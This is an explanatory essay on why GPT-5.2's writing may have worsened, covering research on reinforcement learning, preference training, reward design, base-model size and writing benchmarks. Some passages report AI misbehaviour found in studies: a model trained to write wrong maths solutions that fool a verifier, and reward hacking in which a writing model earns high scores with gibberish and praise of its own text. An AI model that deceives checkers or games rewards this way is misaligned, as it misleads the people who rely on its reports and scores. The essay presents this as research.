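Altman supported his belief that one model can excel at everything by saying that intelligence is "surprisingly fungible". This could mean that training in one skill improves the others, so a model that reasons better should also write better. It could also make the weaker claim that the skills don't interfere with one another, so one model can have all of them if its developers work on each.

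The stronger reading conflicts with Altman's explanation of GPT-5.2. If gains in reasoning readily carried over into writing, the model's prose should have improved without much attention. His explanation fits only the modest reading, that writing takes separate work but improving it doesn't have to make a model worse at coding.

Research on benchmark scores offers some support for the idea that models have a general ability. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to the scores of many models. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it, which means that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

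The researcher called the two possible explanations for this pattern "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. The scores would look much the same either way. Neglecting one ability would do little harm if the deep explanation were right, but if the contingent one were right, that ability would fall behind, as Altman said writing had.

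The researcher found mild evidence for the contingent world in a second pattern, which was much weaker than the first and only borderline statistically significant. Some models were good at using software to carry out tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five most extreme examples were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar investment in mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it. If skill at coding does not make a model good at advanced mathematics, there is even less reason to expect it to make a model write well.

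Epoch AI has also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings, and it was only slightly lower across categories than within them. This gives Altman's view limited support, because the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for writing. Some of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, even if its developers had to work on each skill separately.

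Other researchers disagree about whether models have one general ability. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Ilic found a single factor behind models' scores, while Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). If reasoning and language modelling are partly separate, a developer could greatly improve reasoning without improving language modelling much, though neither is the same as writing well.

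OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025), published on the day the model launched, argued that its abilities were broad. It said that better scores in mathematics reflected "stronger general reasoning and abstraction", which would carry over into coding, data analysis and the design of experiments. These are all closely related to mathematics, and the list does not include prose. The post also described how GPT-5.2 Pro had proved an open result in statistics without being given an outline of the argument, while the people involved concentrated on "verification and clear writing". Finding the proof and explaining it well were therefore separate jobs, but this does not show that the model could not have written the paper, because the people may have preferred to write it themselves.

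If models kept improving at mathematics and code while careful readers found their prose no better, that would be evidence against the claim that better reasoning brings better writing. GPT-5.2 would be an example if its decline in writing was real. A defender of the claim could reply that the prose would have been even worse without the gains in reasoning. One partial test is to give the same writing task to GPT-5.2 Thinking at its lowest and highest reasoning settings and ask readers which text is better. This would show whether more reasoning during the task improves the writing, but not whether earlier training in mathematics did.

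The modest claim is harder to refute, because a single disappointing model could mean that its developers had not tried hard enough. The best evidence against it would be a series of attempts, preferably at more than one company, in which developers worked seriously on both skills and every improvement in prose lowered the coding scores. Specialised writing models that kept beating general ones that cost as much to run would also count against Altman. OpenAI itself has not always relied on one model for everything. When it launched GPT-5.2, it expected to release a separate version for Codex, its coding tool, within weeks.

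## Whether training on checkable answers makes prose worse

If interference made GPT-5.2's prose worse, it most likely came from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Experiments on other models show that this training can make text harder to follow, and that developers can undo much of the damage by also rewarding clarity.

### How a checkable reward can favour cramped text

A correct solution earns the same checkable reward whether it is clear or cramped, so the reward alone favours neither style. Any pressure for brevity favours the cramped one. Long answers cost more to generate, and some developers reduce the reward for them. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists an adjustment for overlong answers among the main features of DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that other researchers have adopted.

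A standard formula shows how much a small penalty can do. Developers usually want training to raise the reward without moving the model too far from its original behaviour. At the best balance between these aims, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to:

original probability × exp(reward/β)

exp is the exponential function, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. When β is small, slight differences in reward change the probabilities a lot.

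Suppose a model can give two versions of a correct answer, a clear one that takes 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a cramped one that takes 250. Before training, the model gives the clear version in 80 per cent of its correct answers. Each correct answer earns 1 point, minus 0.001 points for each token, and β is 0.1.

The clear answer then earns 0.60 and the cramped one 0.75. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by β gives 1.5, and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the odds in favour of the clear answer fall from 4 to about 0.89, and its share drops to 47 per cent. If the developer adds a 0.2 readability bonus, the clear answer earns slightly more than the cramped one and its share rises to 87 per cent.

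| What the developer rewards | Clear answer earns | Cramped answer earns | Clear answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Correctness, less 0.001 per token | 0.60 | 0.75 | 47% |
| The same, plus 0.2 for readability | 0.80 | 0.75 | 87% |

OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for GPT-5.2, so the example shows only what could have happened. The company may have set no penalty for length, or it may already have rewarded readability.

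Rewarding only correctness can also change a model's style if one style reaches the right answer more often. Suppose the model again starts by writing a tidy solution 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise writes a rambling one that tries several methods. On a hard problem, the tidy solution is right 10 per cent of the time and the rambling one 60 per cent. With β at 0.1, a point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000, so wrong answers almost disappear. Of the original answers, 8 per cent were tidy and right and 12 per cent were rambling and right, so the tidy style's share falls to 40 per cent after training, and the text gets worse because it gets longer.

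### Experiments that rewarded only correct answers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that training on checkable answers can make a model's solutions harder to read. The researchers took a model from the GPT-4 family that had been lightly trained on mathematical texts, including proofs written by people, and trained it on grade-school maths problems using a program that checked only whether the final answer was right. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct.

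The researchers showed human contractors solutions from different points in training and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The contractors judged the original model's solutions reliably, but with the trained model's solutions they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their performance declined most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where the calculation above would predict the largest change in style.

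To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues added a second model, the verifier, built with roughly a thousandth of the large model's computing power. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The researchers then trained the large model in two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the other for wrong solutions that fooled it. They used the deceptive solutions to train a better verifier and repeated the process for several rounds.

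By the end of training, people could judge the large model's honest solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's. However, the model's accuracy rose only half as much as when it was trained for correctness alone. The researchers called this shortfall a "legibility tax". The result is good evidence that accuracy and legibility can conflict, at least with this method, and that a developer who wants the highest maths score has a reason to accept worse explanations.

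The implications for GPT-5.2 are less clear, because the model's working and its answer to the reader were the same text in the experiment, whereas GPT-5.2 Thinking's hidden reasoning could become messy without the user seeing it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the reasoning from the explanation to avoid the conflict. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* applies a version of this idea by first training one model to get the answer right, then training a second, a "translator", to put the solution into a form that is easy to check.

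Even though the hidden reasoning and the reply are separate texts, habits from the reasoning could still appear in the reply, because GPT-5.2 writes both. Aladdin Kumar complained that GPT-5.2 corrected itself mid-sentence, which is normal in hidden reasoning but very odd in a finished answer. This is only one user's experience, but it fits this kind of interference better than the other complaints do.

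A more recent paper, *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), measured the same effect in Qwen3-14B, a small open model trained to reason at length. After training on 1,250 reasoning questions with rewards only for correct answers, the model's accuracy on four other tests rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points, but the legibility of its reasoning fell by 2.1 points, from about 93 to 91 out of 100.

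The researchers also tried rewarding reasoning that others could follow. They cut off the model's reasoning a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had three "listener" models finish it. The model got a higher reward when the listeners reached the same answer as it had. This raised legibility by 1.5 points but lowered accuracy by 3.2. Adding this reward to one for correct answers worked badly, because the correctness reward hardly rose during training. The best compromise was to train for legibility with reinforcement learning and then teach the right final answers with ordinary examples, which raised accuracy by 1.8 points and legibility by about 0.9.

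So the conflict may depend partly on how developers combine the aims. These changes in legibility are small, though, and an automated judge scored them from the model's reasoning rather than a finished reply.

Researchers do not agree on a single measure of legibility either. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts shorter reasoning as more efficient for the reader, and also measures repetition and changes of direction. On length alone, the cramped answer of 250 tokens would score better than the clear one of 400. The paper also tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a partial piece of reasoning, and a cramped text could well fail that test. A developer who relied only on length might make GPT-5.2's answers more clipped while believing they had become easier to read.

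### What checkable rewards did to creative writing

Maths solutions are very different from stories and letters. The closest direct test on creative writing is *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on 8,739 writing requests, many of which set rules such as a word limit or a required format. In one version of the training, a text passed if it obeyed every rule and failed otherwise, regardless of its quality.

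The writing got worse. The model's score on WritingBench, a set of 1,239 writing tasks graded by an automated judge, fell from 6.14 to 5.73. On the researchers' own test of 890 prompts, the judge compared each text with a strong answer that human experts had chosen. The original model won 3.93 per cent of these comparisons (about 35), and the trained model won 1.24 per cent (about 11). The model's score on a test of following complicated instructions rose, though, from 74.78 to 83.94 per cent.

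The model wrote worse after this training than before, so the study shows that a checkable reward can damage creative prose. But the model was trained on writing tasks, with a reward that ignored the quality of the writing, so it could easily learn to write dull text that obeyed the rules. Training on maths and code would affect a short story less directly, if at all. The study therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's coding rewards damaged its models' prose. Testing that would require training a model only on code and maths and having readers compare its stories from before and after.

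Rewarding only quality caused the opposite problem. Liao and colleagues trained a model using a reward model based on 200,000 human comparisons. The trained model's writing score rose to 7.05 according to their results table, or 6.35 according to their text, but it became worse at following instructions and its texts grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens. In one example, a doctor wanted to answer a patient's thank-you letter with a reply that opened with an exact sentence. The model wrote a warm reply but left that sentence out.

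### How preference training makes prose predictable

Reward models can also make prose worse by favouring familiar text, which may explain flat writing better than anything to do with code. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people who compare answers tend to prefer text that is easy to process and resembles what they have read before. A reward model trained on those people's choices will then give text a higher score for being conventional.

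To test this, the researchers took answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same question and used base models to measure how probable each answer was, as a proxy for familiarity. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on familiarity, which the researchers call α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where 0 would mean no bias. Some of this could be a reasonable preference for clarity, because a muddled answer can be correct and still be improbable, but a reward model will learn the preference whatever the reason for it.

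With this bias added, the earlier formula raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β, then adjusts for true quality. If α and β are equal, the power is 2. Suppose two openings for a story are equally good, but before training one has an 80 per cent chance and the other 20 per cent. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.64 and 0.04, so after training the common opening has a 94 per cent chance and the other only 6 per cent. This matters most in creative work, where many answers are about equally good.

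Researchers call the result mode collapse, which means that a model keeps giving the same few answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye", three attempts all began with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving a cold side of the bed. A reader who saw only one of these stories might think it was good, and would notice the repetition only after using the model for some time.

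The same study tracked the loss of variety during the training of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage. The researchers asked the copies to write poems and scored how much the poems differed in meaning, out of a maximum of 100 per cent. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 per cent after the model learned to imitate sample answers, and to 10.8 per cent after preference training. Both drops came before the developers trained Tülu 3 on checkable answers, so a model can lose most of its variety without reinforcement learning on maths or code.

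That weakens the argument that training on coding made GPT-5.2's stories seem flat. But OpenAI presumably gave GPT-4.5 preference training too, so this effect would explain the difference between the two models only if OpenAI used more preference training on GPT-5.2, or used it differently.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training a model on examples could make its output either more or less varied, depending on the model and the examples. But it notes that in preference training, collecting more comparisons does not remove the raters' bias towards conventional text.

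Developers can counter the effect, though. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one training method that keeps good but unusual answers in the training data and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Users can also recover some variety without further training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with an estimated probability for each. The resulting stories were about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at work. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 3.01 out of 4 with this method and 1.83 with an ordinary request. The gains for poems and stories were smaller. Preference training had evidently made unusual answers rarer without removing them.

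### Rewarding good writing

One objection to the case for interference is that developers can reward writing too. The bonus in the worked example requires a person or a program to judge which answer is more readable, and researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

One way to score writing is with a rubric, a list of qualities with a score for each. For a condolence letter, the list might include whether it names the person who died and whether it avoids empty phrases. These smaller questions are easier to answer consistently than a vague overall judgement. *Writer-R1* (2026) has a language model draw up a rubric for each request, then score the text item by item and comment on its strengths and faults. *R2-Write* (2026) compared rubric scores from three language models with human judgements on 100 cases. The scores agreed with the human judgements about 90 per cent of the time, and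 almost as often on creative writing alone.

Rubrics work best for faults that someone has thought to list. A model trained on a rubric will learn to satisfy its items, but a letter can satisfy every item and still be lifeless. Rubrics are therefore more promising for addressing the complaints about bullet points and needless caveats than those about dull fiction.

Jia and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained a critic model instead. It compares two texts by identifying the principles relevant to the request, writing a critique and scoring each text from 0 to 10. During training, the writing model produces a group of texts, and the program picks one at random as the standard. Each of the others earns a point if the critic scores it higher than the standard and loses a point otherwise. Because the standard comes from the model's latest output, it becomes harder to beat as the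 model improves.

This training raised a base model's WritingBench score from 6.89 to 8.29 and its score on the researchers' own test from 1.23 to 3.84. The researchers also applied the method to a model that could already follow instructions, and asked people to compare its texts from before and after the training. They judged the later texts better in 47 cases and worse in 13, with no clear difference in the other 106.

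The researchers trained another copy of the base model with an ordinary reward model. Some of the copy's responses turned into gibberish, but it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than the model trained with the critic. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task well. The copy's texts were also about 45 per cent longer and contained roughly seven times as much needless explanation, such as praise for the text itself. GPT-5.2 Instant introduced its poem about the mailman as having "a quiet emotional punch", which looks like a mild case of the same problem, though OpenAI has not said what caused it.

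On a test of cultural and creative writing, the critic agreed with human choices only 57.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The ordinary reward model agreed 64.7 per cent of the time and still produced the gibberish. A reward therefore has to do more than match human choices on typical texts. It also has to remain reliable on the strange texts that a model produces when trained to maximise it, which may be unlike anything in a reward model's training data.

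Developers can also combine rewards for quality with checks by a program or another model. Liao and colleagues' preferred method scores each text for quality, then subtracts enough from any text that breaks a rule to put it below the group's average. For example, if three texts' scores total 19 and the one that scored 8 breaks a rule, a penalty of 4 lowers its score to 4 and the average to 5. Training makes below-average texts less likely, so the model is never rewarded for a well-written text that ignored the request.

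This raised Qwen2.5-32B's WritingBench score to 7.93, compared with 5.73 when the researchers rewarded only rule-following. Its record against the expert-chosen answers also improved, from 3.93 to 11.56 per cent, and it still followed complicated instructions better than the original model. The gibberish that Jia and colleagues found is a good reason not to rely on the WritingBench score alone, but the second test also showed an improvement. Using only one kind of reward harmed the skill that the other rewarded, but carefully combining the two avoided this.

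Some companies were training large general models on a mix of rewards before GPT-5.2 came out. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was trained both on checkable rewards and on its own judgments of its answers against a rubric. OpenAI could have done something similar, and it may have done so.

Research since then shows that rewarding prose is still difficult. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a reward model to judge stories and explain its judgments, partly because general-purpose models can be unreliable judges of creative work. It also notes that human evaluation is expensive and that readers often disagree. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing. It describes a point at which the reward can no longer distinguish human text from generated text and so provides no further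 training signal, even if a careful reader could still tell them apart.

These methods make interference look avoidable, but only if OpenAI had a reward for prose that GPT-5.2 could not easily exploit.

### Whether writing and reasoning improve together

Training for reasoning does not seem to always damage prose. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on eight tasks, including writing short stories, solving maths problems in unusual ways and writing code under odd restrictions, and found that the models that were best at maths and code were not poor writers. The largest commercial and open models led the smaller ones by about 15 per cent in both creative writing and logical reasoning.

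The detailed results give less support to the idea of one general ability. Hou and colleagues scored quality, variety and novelty separately. Models that scored well on quality in one area tended to do so in others, and the same was true of variety. Novelty, meaning how far an answer departs from the usual ones, often correlated weakly or even negatively with the other scores. The large models also had no significant advantage on tests of free association, such as listing ten nouns with as little in common as possible. A model could therefore get better at both code and fiction while its fiction remained predictable, which is close to what GPT-5.2's critics described.

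Comparisons between models cannot rule out that coding training makes a model's prose worse. Large models generally have more training data and computing power, so they can write better than small models even if coding training made their prose worse than it would have been. Suppose a large model scores 75 for prose but would have scored 80 without coding training, while a small model scores 60. If the large model also codes better, a chart of the two models would show coding and prose scores rising together.

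Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a model can be strong at coding and still write well. It nearly matched GPT-5.2 at coding, and Shumer generally rated its writing slightly higher. The comparison doesn't rule out the weaker claim that OpenAI's particular rewards made its model's prose worse while Anthropic's did not.

In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Writing is an open-ended task, so this fits the view that checkable rewards have pushed coding and maths ahead. But the gap can grow even while both abilities improve, as it would if a model's maths score rose from 50 to 90 and its writing score from 60 to 65. Neglect of writing would be enough to explain a gap like that.

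## Whether GPT-4.5 wrote better because it was a larger model

Neglect and interference are both explanations of what happened to GPT-5.2 in post-training. But GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 probably had different base models, and GPT-4.5's was probably much larger. If GPT-4.5 wrote well because of its size, GPT-5.2 never had that skill, so post-training couldn't have removed it, and more work on writing at that stage might not have been enough to match GPT-4.5.

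### What OpenAI said about GPT-4.5

OpenAI tried to improve on its earlier models with GPT-4.5 by doing more pretraining. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) says that extra computing power and data gave the model wider knowledge, better intuition and more creative ideas, without the hidden reasoning that o1 and o3-mini use.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) called GPT-4.5 the company's largest language model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder with early access, wrote that its pretraining used ten times as much computing power as GPT-4's, according to Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025). In an interview quoted by Lockwood, OpenAI's chief system architect said the company spread the training over several clusters of machines because no single cluster was big enough.

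OpenAI did not publish the number of parameters in GPT-4.5, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The newsletter Interconnects guessed 5 to 7 trillion, with about 600 billion used for any one word. This estimate is very rough because the computing power needed for training depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text, and is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together. A tenfold increase in computing power could mean five times the parameters and twice the text, or about three times as much of each.

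People disagreed about whether OpenAI had mainly been trying to improve the prose. Tyler Cowen saw GPT-4.5 as an attempt to improve "on the dimension of aesthetics only". Mowshowitz was sure that OpenAI had hoped for gains in everything. If Mowshowitz was right, the writing improved without being the main goal, as one would expect if larger models write better.

But OpenAI also changed the post-training. It had developed new ways to train a large model on data derived from smaller ones, and in the system card it credited these with improving the model's "understanding of nuance, and natural conversation", which were among the qualities people liked in GPT-4.5. In an example from the launch post, a user said they were having a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replied in a few sentences and asked whether they wanted to talk or would prefer a distraction. OpenAI printed this beside a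 reply with six numbered suggestions, but a smaller model could also be trained to leave out the list.

### Why a larger model might have more styles

Pretraining improves a model's predictions on average over all its training text, so common kinds of writing count for much more than rare ones. Suppose ordinary web articles make up a fifth of the text and comic verse from old newspapers makes up one word in 100,000. An improvement in predicting the articles then lowers the average error 20,000 times as much as an equal improvement in predicting the verse. A small model will therefore use most of its limited capacity on the articles, while a larger one has room left for the verse and thousands of other rare styles.

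Larger models seem to learn more facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5 per cent correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 15 per cent for o3-mini. But on a mathematics competition, o3-mini scored 87.3 per cent and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 per cent. Nathan Labenz, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded that a small model can learn to reason well but that comprehensive knowledge requires a large one. Models learn rare styles from the same text as rare facts, so style may also depend on size, though these scores do not measure style.

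GPT-5.2 is not especially good at recalling facts. Epoch AI lists its score on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, as 37 per cent, against 46 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. That score can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's on the original questions, and recall depends on training data as well as size. But the score is consistent with GPT-5.2 having a fairly small base model.

Even if a large base model can write in more styles, post-training may remove most of that variety, as it did from Tülu 3's poems. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's review came to prefer GPT-4.5's writing after looking closely at some examples, but could not tell whether its greater variety came from the larger base model or from better post-training.

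Another commenter recalled that users had made a similar complaint years earlier, when OpenAI replaced the original GPT-4 with the faster GPT-4 Turbo. Those users said the newer versions were losing their "big model smell", a half-joking term for hard-to-define qualities of large models, even as benchmark scores rose. If that is accurate, complaints about a smaller, cheaper successor began before heavy training on reasoning, so it is harder to attribute them to checkable rewards.

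### How readers judged GPT-4.5 at its launch

Two comparisons from February 2025 show how large GPT-4.5's advantage in writing over an older model seemed at the time, but they can't show how GPT-4.5 compares with GPT-5.2.

In OpenAI's own test, people comparing answers by GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o preferred GPT-4.5's on 63.2 per cent of professional queries, 57.0 per cent of everyday ones and 56.8 per cent of creative ones. Its lead was smallest in creative work, where its reputation later became strongest. OpenAI did not say in its post how many testers or prompts it used.

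A result of 56.8 per cent could mean that GPT-4.5 was usually a little better. It could also mean that testers saw no difference on about 86 prompts in 100 and chose each model equally often on those, while GPT-4.5 was clearly better on the other 14. Mowshowitz wished the testers had been able to answer "about the same", which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. Both models had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, so more recent training data does not explain GPT-4.5's win.

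Karpathy gave five prompts to GPT-4.5 and an older model, posted the pairs of answers on X without labels and asked readers to vote. Willison identified the older model as GPT-4o, while Investing.com called it GPT-4. GPT-4.5 won only the first round, taking 56 per cent of the vote when the two models traded jokes at each other's expense. It got 43 per cent for a stand-up routine about OpenAI, 36 per cent for the to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome, and 35 per cent each for a new literary genre and a poem in the voice of a nostalgic, retired search engine.

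The result surprised Karpathy, who had thought GPT-4.5 better in tone, cadence and creativity. Some people blamed the voters. Peter Wildeford, for example, said that ranking models by their writing requires recognising good writing, "and many of you are not good at that". They may be partly right, since Zhang and colleagues found that people comparing answers tend to favour familiar text. But if every vote against GPT-4.5 counts as proof of bad taste, no poll could show that it wrote badly. Mowshowitz, who thought the model had excellent taste, agreed with the majority in four of the five rounds. He preferred the older model's answer in three, each time because he thought both were bad and GPT-4.5's was slightly worse. One LessWrong commenter was struck mostly by how similar the answers were.

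Five prompts are also very few, however many people voted. If both models had had an equal chance of winning each round, GPT-4.5 would still have lost at least four rounds about 19 per cent of the time. The vote also compared single short texts, while GPT-4.5's admirers often had long conversations in mind. Aaron Ng, who called it the best model anywhere, had kept one chat going for two days, and the vote could easily have missed what he liked.

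The two comparisons give reason to doubt that size makes an obvious difference to prose. They may understate the effect, though, because GPT-4o could have been trained with several times as much computing power as the original GPT-4. One LessWrong commenter guessed that GPT-4.5 was trained with only three or four times as much as GPT-4o.

### What the prices reveal

OpenAI charges developers separately for the text they send to a model (input) and the text it writes (output).

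| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 |
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21 | $168 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |

GPT-4.5 cost 43 times as much as GPT-5.2 for input and 11 times as much for output. A model that uses more parameters does more arithmetic for every token, so this price gap suggests that GPT-4.5 was much larger. GPT-4o is a better comparison because OpenAI sold both models at the same time and had much the same hardware for each. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output.

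Price is a poor measure of how much larger GPT-4.5 was. The ratio of its price to GPT-5.2's is different for input and output, whereas it would be the same if size alone set the price. GPT-5.2 Pro costs twelve times as much as GPT-5.2, and more than GPT-4.5 for output, but this may be because it thinks for longer rather than because its base model is huge. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that an earlier Pro model, o3-pro, used the same underlying model as o3 and thought for longer. OpenAI can also choose its profit margin, and it said it charged more for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1 because GPT-5.2 was "a more capable model". Better engineering also lowers running costs. *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) describes how a better way of dividing up the work within each chip made text generation over 20 per cent faster.

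### How GPT-4.5 disappeared

On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI told developers that it would remove the model from its API. It did so on 14 July, according to its *Deprecations* page, and recommended GPT-4.1 instead. Techzine reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was as good or better in important areas at a much lower cost, and that the company wanted to prioritize future models.

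GPT-4.5 lasted longer in ChatGPT, though not everyone had access throughout. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that GPT-4.5 had vanished from ChatGPT and that GPT-5 could not replace it for writing. By May 2026, paying users could select GPT-4.5 in their settings. OpenAI then announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 27 June 2026.

OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API five months before it released GPT-5.2, so researchers could never run the same large set of prompts through both models under the same settings. Until June 2026, subscribers could still compare them by hand in ChatGPT, but ChatGPT adds its own instructions and may adapt its answers to the user. Comparisons now have to rely on texts that GPT-4.5 wrote before it was withdrawn.

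On 22 January 2026, four days before the town hall, OpenAI also rewrote the standing instructions that set GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, to make the model more conversational. A company can change a model's tone this way without any training, let alone a new base model, so size is a weak explanation for complaints about tone. Size is a more plausible explanation for dull stories and a narrow range of voices.

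### What is known about the GPT-5 models' base

Aidan Clark said OpenAI had improved GPT-5.2's pretraining, but the company has confirmed very little else. It has not published the size of GPT-5.2's base model or said which earlier model, if any, that base model came from.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because post-training was giving better returns and the company could not yet do enough of it on a model as large as GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, described a similar trade-off between pretraining, post-training and running the finished model. According to Transformer, that trade-off had not favoured pretraining over the previous year.

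If Epoch AI is right, the size explanation partly overlaps with Altman's. On that account, OpenAI had limited computing power and put it into reasoning, which was part of the reason it used a smaller base model. But the fix would be more expensive than Altman implied, because focusing more on writing in post-training would not make the base model larger.

The clearest public claim about the base models came with GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026. The Next Web called it the company's "first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5". *GPT-5.5 Spud doesn't quite have the big model smell* (2026), a post on the developer blog I Like Kill Nerds, attributes the claim to OpenAI and adds that all the models in between shared one base. The passage in OpenAI's launch post about the chips used to train GPT-5.5 does not mention a new base model.

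Taken literally, the claim leaves open whether GPT-5.2 was built on GPT-4.5's base model or an older one. If both models shared a base, size could not explain why GPT-5.2 wrote worse, but the prices make that unlikely. An older, smaller base with some further pretraining would fit both the prices and Clark's remark, since a company can continue pretraining a model without starting from scratch.

### GPT-5.5 as a test

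If the reports are right, GPT-5.5 is a partial natural experiment, because OpenAI changed the base model but kept much of the product around it. If the base model matters most, the writing should improve noticeably between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, rather than gradually from GPT-5.2 onwards, in both the quick and the reasoning versions. Fiction and imitation, which draw on a wide range of styles, should improve more than the use of bullet points and caveats, which post-training can fix.

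This prediction depends on the new base being larger, and a retrained base isn't necessarily larger. OpenAI hinted at greater size when it wrote that larger models are often slower but that GPT-5.5 was as fast as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 costs two to three times as much as GPT-5.2, but only a fifth as much as GPT-4.5 for output and a fifteenth as much for input. It may just have a newer base of moderate size, trained on better data.

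Other changes make the result harder to interpret. OpenAI concentrated GPT-5.5's post-training on coding and office work, and if checkable rewards damage prose, that training could have hidden any benefit from the new base model. But Altman had said in January that OpenAI would try to improve the writing, so any improvement could come from that work instead. The model also uses fewer tokens for many tasks, which might make its explanations terser. On 28 May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make it easier to read and less reliant on bullet points, so opinions from before and after that date are about different versions of the model.

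The first signs did not support the size explanation. The blogger at I Like Kill Nerds thought GPT-5.5 felt like a polished GPT-5.4, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that it was outside the top five in most of the rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers. But the blogger also suggested that OpenAI might be saving a more ambitious version of the new base model for later, and LMArena's voters judge answers on much more than their prose.

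OpenAI could run a far better test by giving the base models of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 identical post-training, then running a blind comparison of their stories and letters. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this, because it has released neither base model.

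## How GPT-5.2's writing scored in tests

Most of the evidence so far for a decline in OpenAI's prose has been complaints, but several groups have tested GPT-5.2's writing more systematically, with very different results. It ranked near the top when language models judged short stories, behind Gemini and Claude when professional writers judged a mix of tasks, and well below GPT-4.5 when the public voted on creative writing.

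### What professional writers thought

Surge AI ran the most careful of these tests, Hemingway-bench, in early 2026. The judges were screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers who work through the company's platform. They made more than 5,000 comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which models had written them. They rated each answer's overall quality and eight narrower qualities, including coherence, humour, verbosity and whether it reflected what the user wanted but hadn't said.

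Some prompts were ordinary requests, such as a bedtime story, a complicated business document or an email to a landlord. Others were harder, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry.

Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places. Surge tested GPT-5.2 as both "GPT-5.2 Chat", which appears to be Instant, and "GPT-5.2 (API)", which is Thinking. Drawing on the judges' explanations, Surge described Chat as solid and unflashy at practical, everyday writing. It called the API version excellent at professional tasks like emails and marketing copy but said it struggled with more creative ones, roughly as one would expect of a model that OpenAI had designed for office work.

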